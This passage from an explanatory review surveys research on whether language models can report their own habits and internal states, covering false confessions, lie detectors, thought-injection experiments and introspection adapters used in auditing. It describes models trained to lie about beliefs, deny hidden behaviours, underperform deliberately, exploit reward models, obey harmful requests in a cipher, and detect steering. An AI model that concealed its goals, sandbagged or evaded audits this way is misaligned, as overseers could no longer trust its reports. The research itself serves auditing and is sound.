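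Zeng and colleagues trained three open models by rewarding correct predictions, and all three improved on new material. The researchers then tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model does, the comparison Binder and colleagues had relied on. The results were inconsistent. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but when Qwen was compared with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each was better at predicting its own behaviour in one task. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself.

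A self-report might still help an auditor who treats it only as a suggestion. In preliminary experiments, Zeng and colleagues used self-reports in red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The reports yielded useful hypotheses, but the effects were small and depended on the setting. An attacker could also use self-reports, such as a model's explanation of why it refused a harmful request.

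This modest use seems the most defensible. If the shopping assistant says that customers who mention a gift are more likely to hear about Ostrel, the tester can run 100 requests that mention a gift and 100 that don't. If the assistant was wrong, she has wasted 200 requests, but she would have published a falsehood if she had put its claim straight into her findings.

### An innocent model confesses

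Blandfort and Pawar's study found flattering answers, but a model can also confess falsely. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute put 22 yes-or-no audit questions to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a hidden objective. By their count, it falsely confessed on four. It said that it had a hidden objective, a goal it wasn't meant to disclose to users, and a hidden goal related to how people evaluate it, and that it pursued whatever behaviour it believed reward models would score highly. The paper's text lists a fifth admission, about the model concealing its motivations, which is missing from the table of answers.

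The same model answered no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". A model with a settled view of itself would presumably give the same answer whether the question said "hidden" or "secret".

Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a copy that other researchers, following the hidden-objective auditing exercise, had trained to exploit reward models. On the eleven questions about this flaw in the published table, the flawed copy admitted to it three times and the model without the flaw four times. An auditor with only these answers might well have accused the wrong model. The flawed copy also confessed to a secret plan to take over the world, which nobody had trained into it.

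Some models confess falsely more often than others. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions on three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none. On questions about four other habits that nobody had trained into the models, Llama 3.3 70B confessed 17.5 to 20% of the time, and two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

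A tester can therefore judge how strong the evidence from a confession is by putting the same questions to a copy of the model from before the suspicious training. If that earlier copy also claims to favour Ostrel, the assistant's confession is weak evidence. Confessions are better evidence when a model never confesses falsely, but the tester would still need to know whether it confesses when it does have the tendency.

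### Why a lie detector can't fill the gap

Models deny things that are true, but a lie detector would catch those denials only if they were lies. Cooney and colleagues use a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. If someone fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the words automatically.

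The same goes for habits. The shopping assistant's claim that it favours no brand is false. But if the assistant has no usable information about its own bias, the claim doesn't contradict anything it believes, and a perfect lie detector would correctly report no lie. The tester would learn that the assistant was honest and might wrongly conclude that it was fair. Cooney and colleagues think a developer could probably train a model with bad goals that it couldn't report even if it were honest, because it would be too unaware of them.

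This also makes lie detectors hard to evaluate, because researchers need to test them on models known to be lying. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a detector doesn't flag such a model, researchers can't tell whether the detector missed a lie or the model wasn't lying.

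They therefore built 13 model organisms whose written reasoning shows the belief. One type believes that the user is a woman, uses this when it matters, and denies it when asked. Asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew and then said it didn't. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the researchers tested the models on new kinds of task where it would matter. Another type, which deliberately fails maths questions, reasoned about doing so on 94% of the new tasks. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the underlying model, so some doubt about that belief remains.

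The researchers tested four detectors. One was a separate language model that read the reasoning and the reply. Two were probes on activations, including a new one that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?". The fourth asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for patterns in the probabilities of its answers. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it correctly identifies as honest. Guessing gives 0.5.

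All four detectors did fairly well on models instructed to lie. The researchers tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, and the detectors generally worked better on the more capable ones. The detectors did much worse on models trained to lie. The older probe's score fell from 0.85 to 0.52, the score for the unrelated questions from 0.85 to 0.50, and the new probe's from 0.81 to 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which made the lies easier to detect.

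To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave an ordinary model written instructions to conceal a belief about the user's gender. The new probe scored 0.85 on this version, so training probably explains its decline. The older probe and the unrelated questions did no better than guessing, even on this version. Both methods seem to detect the kinds of lies in their training data, such as wrong answers to factual questions, but not this kind of denial.

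Cooney and colleagues also re-examined the older probe's original results, which Seth and Sankarapu had cited. The released code set the alarm threshold differently from the published description. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the catch rate on one of the original datasets fell from 96% to 73.2%.

They conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They think detectors could still be useful alongside other audit methods.

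### Can both sets of results be right?

Blandfort and Pawar offer one explanation, based on an experiment modelled on Binder and colleagues' work. They trained four models on up to 30,000 examples to predict features of their next reply. The models became much more accurate on new prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B rising from 45.8% to 73.6% and Qwen3-30B from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the score for Llama's reports of its general habits barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19, and the other three models showed no clear gain. A model can apparently learn to predict what it will say next without learning how it usually behaves. The experiment reproduced the training gain in *Looking Inward* but not the comparison with other models, so it doesn't show whether the skill involves privileged access.

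They hypothesize that the difference lies in where the information is. When a model reads a prompt, its activations may already contain something about the coming reply, and training only has to teach the model to report it. But no single conversation calculates a rate, such as the assistant picking Ostrel 710 times in 1,000, which exists only as the combined result of many separate calculations. Researchers could test the idea by training a probe to predict a model's overall rates from its activations, though a failed probe would not prove that the information was absent.

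This explanation doesn't cover everything. Writing insecure code is a habit rather than a single reply. So is acting on the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o, and the model could partly report those preferences. General knowledge about AI assistants can't explain these reports either, because a typical assistant isn't supposed to write insecure code and nobody could guess a made-up Macbeth's preference about ceiling height. The objection that undermines most of the correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* therefore doesn't apply to these results.

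How well a model knows its own habits probably depends on the kind of habit. In the experiments with encouraging results, researchers instilled one behaviour through a short period of training on thousands of examples that all encouraged it. The model could already describe that behaviour in words, so the training may have strengthened the description along with the behaviour. The tendencies studied in *Strangers to Themselves* emerged from each model's whole training, and no part of that training rewarded the model for keeping track of them.

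The two kinds of experiment also test different abilities, and naming a habit is easier than saying where it is strongest. The shopping assistant might correctly report that it leans towards Ostrel but be unable to say whether it does so more for expensive kettles than for cheap ones. It would then pass Betley and colleagues' test but score about zero on Blandfort and Pawar's.

On this account, the assistant is more likely than most models to describe its own behaviour usefully, because a few thousand similar conversations gave it a single habit that is easy to name. But the same conversations also trained it to sound impartial, and models tend to deny things like favouring a brand for profit. The tester would therefore have good reason to run her trials whichever answer it gave.

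## Can a model report what is happening inside it?

The engineer's probe can predict whether the shopping assistant will recommend Ostrel before the assistant writes the first word of its reply. Suppose she asks the assistant at that moment whether it is leaning towards a brand. An accurate report is at least possible because this lean, unlike a habit, exists within a single calculation. She can check the report only if she knows the right answer, so most researchers put a state into the model's activations themselves and then ask the model about it.

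### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection in a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) quotes a permissive definition by Comșa and Shanahan, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to that state. The assistant would meet this definition if it leaned towards Ostrel and the lean caused it to say so. It would also meet it if it wrote three paragraphs praising Ostrel, read them back and concluded that it must prefer Ostrel, even though any customer could reach the same conclusion by reading those paragraphs.

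Song and colleagues exclude that case by requiring privileged access. Under their definition, the process that produces the report must be more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computing or less.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this requirement but argue that introspection in the strong sense also needs a separate monitoring process, a calculation whose input is a representation of another calculation in the same system. A model uses its own activations even when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. People seem to have something like a monitoring process, since two people can score equally well on a test yet differ in how well they know which of their answers are wrong.

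Lindsey, who works at Anthropic and was the first author of the study of how Claude adds 36 and 59, sets four conditions of his own for a model's report of its internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state. That influence must run inside the model instead of through text it has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it is about to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation made that word the likeliest. Lindsey wouldn't count this report because it fails the fourth condition, and he concedes that his own experiments give only indirect evidence on that condition.

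### Planting a thought

His main experiment starts by finding a list of numbers to stand for a word such as "bread". The model reads the request "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He does the same for 100 other words and subtracts their average:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. He built 50 of these vectors, for words from "dust" to "xylophones".

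He then tells the model in an ordinary message that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From the line before this question until the end of the reply, he adds the vector, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8, to the activations at one layer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the replies. A reply succeeds only if it makes sense and claims to detect an injected thought before naming the right word. If the model writes "bread" and only then says that bread must be the injected thought, the reply fails, because the model could have inferred the answer from its own output.

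Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the vector was injected at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Other Claude models succeeded less often. None of the released models reported detecting anything in 100 trials without an injection. Models that had been through only the main stage of training often reported injections that hadn't happened and did no better than guessing, so success seems to depend heavily on the later stages of training.

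The 20% is a rough figure. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and 10 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 33%. Picking the best of many combinations also tends to inflate the result.

Even at that hit rate, a positive report is informative because there are almost no false alarms. If half the trials contain an injection and the false-alarm rate is at most 3%, a positive report is right at least 87% of the time (0.20 / 0.23). The absence of a correct report is much less informative, lowering the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

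Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that injecting a vector makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the vectors while asking 20 questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model didn't say yes any more often. The second was that the model claims a detection because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. When he invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded 18% of the time.

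Most of the effect disappeared when he didn't explain the experiment to the model. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 replies in 50 suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Testers therefore can't count on a model to volunteer that something is wrong.

### Did you mean to say that?

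A related experiment tested what a model says about its intentions. Lindsey gave a model a sentence unrelated to bread, asked which word came to mind, and wrote "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model normally called it an accident. But if he added the bread vector to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word "bread" had no such effect.

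So the model's answer depended partly on what its activations had contained before it answered, as an honest report would. The same experiment shows that someone who can edit a model's activations can make it claim an intention it never formed and invent a reason that may sound convincing.

This effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the model and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models introspect through several narrow mechanisms, not one general faculty. If he is right, a model that passes one of these tests may fail another, so the engineer would have to test reports about brand preferences separately.

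### Everyone thinks of apples

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model both detected a thought and named it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately in very large open models, using his 50 words and 771 more. The table gives their results beside his. The ranges cover the layers at which they added the vectors. The last column shows the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the clean control trials at 95% confidence, calculated as for the 3,000 clean trials.

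| Model | Claimed a detection | Also named the right word | False alarms | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | no single figure given | about 20%, at the best layer | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |

At the weakest layers, the open models' detection rates are below the upper limit for false alarms, so only the stronger layers are good evidence. At those layers, the models often detected an injection but failed to identify it. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

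Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model does name the right word, they think it does so because the vector is still pushing it to talk about that word. Two further experiments support their view. When they stopped adding the vector before the reply began, the model named the word correctly far less often. When they had the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation, correct naming improved much more than detection of the injection. At one layer, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

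Lindsey partly agrees. He finds it unsurprising that a model talks about an injected concept once it has noticed something, and he finds the noticing more interesting. The successes in his experiment therefore show less than they seem to, because naming the thought, which sounds most like introspection, may be ordinary steering. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons when asked about a choice they had really made.

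A model's reports of noticing an injection also partly reflect a readiness to agree. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at many layers, a steered Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it claimed an injection of its own more often than it made any of these other claims, so some evidence of noticing remains after discounting for its readiness to agree, though less than the raw rates suggest.

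### Changing the prompt instead

A model that reports interference whenever something seems odd might not be monitoring its internals at all. Singh and colleagues tested this with a condition they call gaslighting, in which they left the activations alone and inserted lines such as "You can't stop thinking about apples" into the prompt.

They first offered the models two answers, injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B behaved much like Claude, raising few false alarms and detecting a fair share of injections. But both also reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported an injection.

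The researchers then explained that there were three kinds of trial and asked the models which one they were in. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection. Gemma mostly said nothing had happened. Qwen detected interference slightly more often than before but didn't distinguish the two kinds. Singh and colleagues conclude that success when there are two possible answers may reflect a general sense that something is irregular, not specific access to internal states.

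This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a detection as proof of self-monitoring, but the experiment has weaknesses. The model can read the gaslighting lines in its prompt. If it can't tell that someone has manipulated a prompt containing "You can't stop thinking about apples", it may have misunderstood the task, and its failure would then reveal little about introspection. The researchers also report that results varied with the wording of the question.

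They also injected their vectors very early, mostly at layer 2 and never later than layer 8, because the models detected them best there. Llama 70B has 80 layers, so a concept added at layer 2 passes through nearly all the processing that a written word does, and the model may have little left to tell the two apart by. Lindsey got his best results by injecting two-thirds of the way through Claude, but outsiders can't run the three-way test on that model because they can't access its activations.

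Lindsey found some evidence that Claude can distinguish a thought from a text. He added a word's vector to the activations on an unrelated sentence and, in separate runs, asked the model to repeat the sentence or to say which word came to mind. All the models he tested could do both with the same sentence more often than expected by chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. However, each prompt specified which of the two to report. In the three-way test, the model has to work out where the disturbance came from, which is harder and closer to what an auditor would want to know.

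### Shuffling the labels

Other researchers have asked models to report activations that arise naturally, rather than thoughts planted in them. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They trained a probe to separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, and labelled each sentence according to where the model's activations fell along the probe's direction. The model saw some sentences with their labels and had to predict the labels of new ones. The model did well, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

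It could also have succeeded by noticing that one label went with bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues state the requirement in terms of information. Let t be the text, h the activations it produces, y the label, and I(t; y) how much the text reveals about the label. A test of privileged access needs a low I(t; y) and a high I(h; y), so that someone who has only the text can't do the task.

To test this more directly, they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The new probe still finds a definite direction in the activations, but one that has no meaning. A model that could read its own activations might still learn to report it, but a model that relied on the meaning of the sentences could not. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, fell to roughly the score they would have got by always giving the more common label.

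The researchers found the same shortcut in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. That study asked models to predict which of two competing beliefs was stronger in their activations, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. Gemma 3 27B chose among three levels of strength for the true belief and was correct 48% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the initial numbers for the two names, "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time.

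These controls show that the original successes don't require introspection, but they don't prove that the models lack it. A meaningless direction may be too faint for a model to pick out from a few hundred examples, even if the model can report states that matter to its work.

### Between the injection and the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) examines what happens inside Gemma 3 27B when the model detects a disturbance. The paper finds two stages. Some early features respond to the disturbance, and these suppress later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer no.

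A default of answering "no" would explain a puzzling result in Lederman and Mahowald's data. In trials where the model denied any injection, they applied the model's final step to the activations of earlier layers to see which answer it favoured partway through. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection. Later layers then lowered it again.

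The denial seems to come from training. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) summarises Macar and colleagues as tracing the ability to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers. Macar and colleagues also raised detection reports by about 75% on new concepts by adding a single general-purpose vector, which left most of the underlying calculation unchanged. Detection rates therefore reflect how readily a model says yes as well as how much it detects, and a developer could change the first without changing the second.

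A developer can also train this skill. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to detect steering. By Singh and colleagues' account, their version of Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. In Gemma 2 9B, Rivera and Africa found that the injected vector's effect rotated gradually from layer to layer towards the same direction, whatever the concept. At layer 41, adding the rotated vector triggered a report, but adding the original vector or random noise of the same size did not. Disabling small groups of attention heads made almost no difference, so the detector seems to be spread widely across the model.

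This makes results harder to interpret for testers who rely on steering. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) draws the safety lesson from Rivera and Africa's work that a model can detect steering. If the engineer steers against the Ostrel direction and the assistant stops recommending Ostrel, the steering may have removed the lean, or the assistant may have changed its behavior because it detected the interference. Training for detection can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and Macar and colleagues see a similar tension between introspection and refusal in many current models.

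None of this settles whether the models introspect. Singh and colleagues point out that the circuit in Gemma may be an ordinary anomaly detector whose output happens to concern the model itself. They also warn that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for one task instead of developing a general ability, which limits what we can infer from Rivera and Africa's result about models without that training.

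### How happy are you, from 0 to 9?

A model can rate its moods on a numerical scale, as people often do, without anyone altering its activations. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had small open models hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday subjects such as meal planning. At each turn he asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. He asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

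The printed answers were nearly useless, because the models repeated the same one or two numbers. Martorell therefore used the probabilities behind them:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If a model assigns a probability of 10% to 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, it will usually print 7, but its expected rating is 7.2. At the next turn it might print 7 again while the expected rating drops to 6.8.

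Martorell compared these ratings with readings from probes that he had trained on pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad. He took the readings from the model's previous response, before he asked the question. In the first version of the paper, the ratings and readings correlated at 0.40 to 0.76 in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Steering the model along the happy direction raised its happiness rating, so the link was causal. Martorell found an even closer match in a larger Llama model, and presented numeric self-report as a viable way to track a model's emotional states.

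The latest version, which he wrote with Bianchi and retitled *Don't Ask*, recommends almost the opposite. Asking the model about its state changes that state. The model's ratings mostly match probe readings taken after the question, and they don't reliably reflect its state beforehand. The first version also took its readings before the question, so the result has reversed, not only its interpretation.

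The ratings weren't specific either. Averaged over the four states, the rating for one state matched a different state's probe better than its own in six of seven models. That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one probe against the best of three others. But the models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). The ratings may reflect the mood of the conversation more than the state of the model.

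Steering still moved the ratings in the latest version, so they still meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Martorell and Bianchi accept this but advise against using such a rating as a measure unless someone has shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question was asked, since a report can be caused by a state and still describe it poorly.

### An injected pain

The states Martorell studied arose on their own, so a probe's reading had to serve as the ground truth. Ferrara returned to planting a state. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness, other negative emotions and painless bodily sensations. Ferrara added this direction to three models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, while they worked on neutral tasks. He then asked them whether anything had changed,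 offering five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

His controls are the most thorough of any study described here. Some runs had no vector, and others had random vectors scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the pain direction did. In a text-only condition, the model saw the answer it had written under the pain direction, but with no vector in its activations. If it named pain as often in this condition as it did with the vector present, it could have got the idea from its own words.

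The models almost never named the pain. In 52,920 reports that Ferrara collected from the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, the injected state added essentially nothing to what the text already revealed. The larger Qwen, with 32 billion weights, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. At the highest dose, Llama reported a change in 8 of 120 trials (6.7%) where the text alone didn't lead it to report one, but it didn't call the change pain. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which a model can detect that something has changed without identifying what.

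A model may be able to report a state only while it is in that state, so Ferrara kept the vector on during both the question and the answer. At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a much higher dose, they often stopped answering and wrote self-loathing prose. Llama then named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages by someone else. Only one setup, the smaller Qwen with an add-on that removes its trained denial of feelings, named pain in itself significantly more often than in someone else's text. The difference was 2.2 percentage points.

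Yet the activations just before the report contained the information, since a probe reading them distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. The state also affected what the models did. Ferrara offered the larger Qwen a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It chose deletion 80 to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, compared with 16 to 29% with the sadness direction.

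Ferrara also trained the models to report the state. He fine-tuned a small add-on with transcripts worded identically in every condition, so that only the activations could reveal the condition. The trained models named the right condition on all 40 new tasks, but they had mostly learned to label particular directions. When he trained them on pain, fear, joy and some others and then injected sadness, Qwen called it pain every time.

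"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state Ferrara injected. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel" under this direction, it produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and none of its 160 completions across all the directions and doses used a word for physical pain. If the state was closer to shame, none of Ferrara's five options would have described it accurately. But this can't explain why every report from the larger Qwen, without the add-on, was that nothing had changed. The smaller models' reports also didn't reveal the state when they could describe themselves freely.

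When Ferrara injected joy, calm, the ocean or music into the smaller Qwen at the highest dose, the probability of the matching answer often rose more than any other answer's, though seldom enough to change what the model said. Pain and sadness never had this effect. Lindsey had also found that Opus 4.1 reported some contents better than others, and was best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". How clearly a model represents something therefore doesn't determine whether it can report it, and a correct report about the ocean doesn't show that a report about distress would be correct too.

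### What would settle it

Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, a researcher only has to change a model's internal state and show that the model's report changes to match. Claude has passed this test for some injected words. Ferrara's models failed it for pain until he trained them.

Song and colleagues would want the model to identify its own state better than an outsider can. Ferrara ran a version of this comparison by having an ordinary copy of each model read the steered copy's answers. At the highest dose, the ordinary copy recognised pain in 15 to 79% of them. The 79% came from the smaller Qwen with the add-on, which named pain in itself only 2.2% of the time, so in this case the outsider identified the state better than the model did.

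Lindsey would be more confident if someone found the representation his last condition requires, which is a representation of having a thought about bread and not just of bread. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* defends a slightly less demanding standard. It counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change, the change influences the report through a path inside the model, and the report doesn't just translate the injected concept into words. On this view, anomaly detection is a form of introspection, not an alternative explanation to it.

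Singh and colleagues say that behaviour alone could not settle whether a model is introspecting. They would expect an introspective model to pass the three-way test, but would also want to see that its monitoring can be separated from its ordinary processing. For example, disabling part of the model might ruin its reports about its own answers without making the answers worse. That would be strong evidence, and researchers have the tools to look for it in open models.

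The engineer at the shop needs to know whether the assistant's reports about brands are accurate and whether they give her information she couldn't get more easily. She can find out without settling whether the assistant has a separate monitoring process. She could add the Ostrel direction to the assistant's activations in half of her trials and ask it in every trial whether it is leaning towards a brand. She could then give the same transcripts to an unmodified copy and ask it to guess whether the assistant was leaning towards one. If the copy's guesses are as accurate as the assistant's reports, she should read the transcripts instead of asking the assistant.

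## Can a model be trained to reveal what it has learned?

Plunkett and colleagues' training exercise suggested that a model can contain information about itself that it reports only after training. An auditor would like to draw out this information from a model whose habits she doesn't know, but she has no correct answers to train it on.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) get round this by giving hundreds of other models known habits and training one small add-on that makes each model state its habit. They then attach the add-on to a model that wasn't used in the training.

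### Hundreds of copies and one add-on

The researchers fine-tuned several hundred copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to behave in different ways. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject. Another added mistakes when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. To get training examples for a copy, they usually instructed the original model to behave in the chosen way and recorded its replies.

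The researchers stored each copy as the original weights plus a small set of changes, called an adapter, using a common technique called LoRA. Anyone with the weights can attach or remove an adapter. The introspection adapter is a second adapter added on top. The researchers attached the same one to every copy and asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. They then adjusted the introspection adapter so that each copy became more likely to answer correctly, for example by saying that it adds errors when asked to fix spelling.

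In symbols, M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of changes that gives copy i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter. The question is x and the correct description is y. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x), where p comes from M + Δᵢ + A

Here p is the probability that copy i assigns to the correct description when the introspection adapter is attached. An example adds 0.69 to the average if p is 0.5, but only 0.11 if p is 0.9. Training changes A but not M or any Δᵢ.

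One adapter has to produce hundreds of different descriptions in response to similar questions, so it can't succeed by memorising one answer and has to use something that differs between the copies. The researchers also removed some easy clues, for example by rewriting training replies that openly stated the copy's rule.

The adapter still tended to invent behaviours, so they added a stage of preference optimisation. They had set aside 10% of the behaviours. They collected the adapter's reports on the copies with those behaviours and had a language model score each one from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

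The finished adapter works only on models derived from the same original. This would suit the developer of the general-purpose model behind the shopping assistant, who could train one adapter at considerable expense and then cheaply attach it to every customer's version, including the retailer's.

### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether the adapter works on unfamiliar models by using a set of flawed models built by another team. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, slightly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they fine-tuned some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents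 describing a model that behaved that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The models needed this last step, training against confession, because many of them admitted to their habits. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. The more effective version of the training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%. The models trained on documents may have confessed more often because they had read thousands of descriptions of their habits and could repeat them, while the models trained on conversations had only practised their habits and had to put them into words themselves.

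In the test, an AI investigator talks to each model, uses one extra tool, and submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a judge finds at least one guess correct. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, 44% with the best tool that used the model's internals, and about 37% with conversation alone.

The adapter's lead may be smaller than this. In a later revision of *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best tool that works from outside the model and 35.5% for conversation alone. The adapter's 59% comes from the earlier version, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a tester without access to the weights now seems able to do about as well.

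One outside method makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The investigator tried this on a model that praised only Anthropic researchers, a bias that normal conversation had rarely exposed. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

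Like the hidden-objective auditing exercise, *AuditBench* includes only models with planted flaws, so it can't show how often these tools would lead to a false accusation.

### Symptoms without the cause

The adapter also found a flaw that its training had not covered. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain English but obey them when the user writes in a cipher. A customer could create such a model through a company's fine-tuning service, using data that looks harmless or unreadable. The researchers had another model summarize the adapter's reports as five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run. The reports described the willingness to obey harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher.

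The results were patchier on a reconstruction of the model from the hidden-objective auditing exercise, which has 52 implanted behaviours that all serve the goal of pleasing reward models. Over 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of the behaviours with the adapter attached and 2 without it. It never stated the goal, so an auditor would still not have known why the model behaved in these ways. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on copies that mostly had a single behaviour to report, so it had little practice at finding what several behaviours have in common.

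The model is also less likely to report flaws it had before the adapter was trained. The researchers tested two *AuditBench* behaviours. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported one 22% of the time and the other 26%. When they started from a model that already had the behaviour and trained a new adapter on copies of that model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A developer examining a new general-purpose model faces the second situation, because she has no earlier version without the flaw.

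The adapter works best on behaviours like those it was trained on. In experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adapters trained on seven categories of behaviour correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories, but their performance on *AuditBench* levelled off at about 10%. A developer worried about hidden brand preferences should therefore include some biased shopping assistants among the training copies.

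But the adapter would then be more likely to report brand preferences where there are none. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it often falsely reports behaviours from its own training, commonly that the model plays down medical emergencies. When the researchers added training copies with harmless behaviours, such as acting as a safety-conscious medical expert, the rate of correct reports on *AuditBench* models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the harmless copies made the adapter less inclined to report harm. Some of its success on *AuditBench* may therefore come from a general tendency to report harm, which helps there because every model has something wrong with it.

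### One report of underperformance

False reports matter a lot when the flaw is rare. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two of the deliberately underperforming models from the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models with unrelated flaws.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is underperforming on purpose, asks it one question with the adapter attached, and gets such a claim. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

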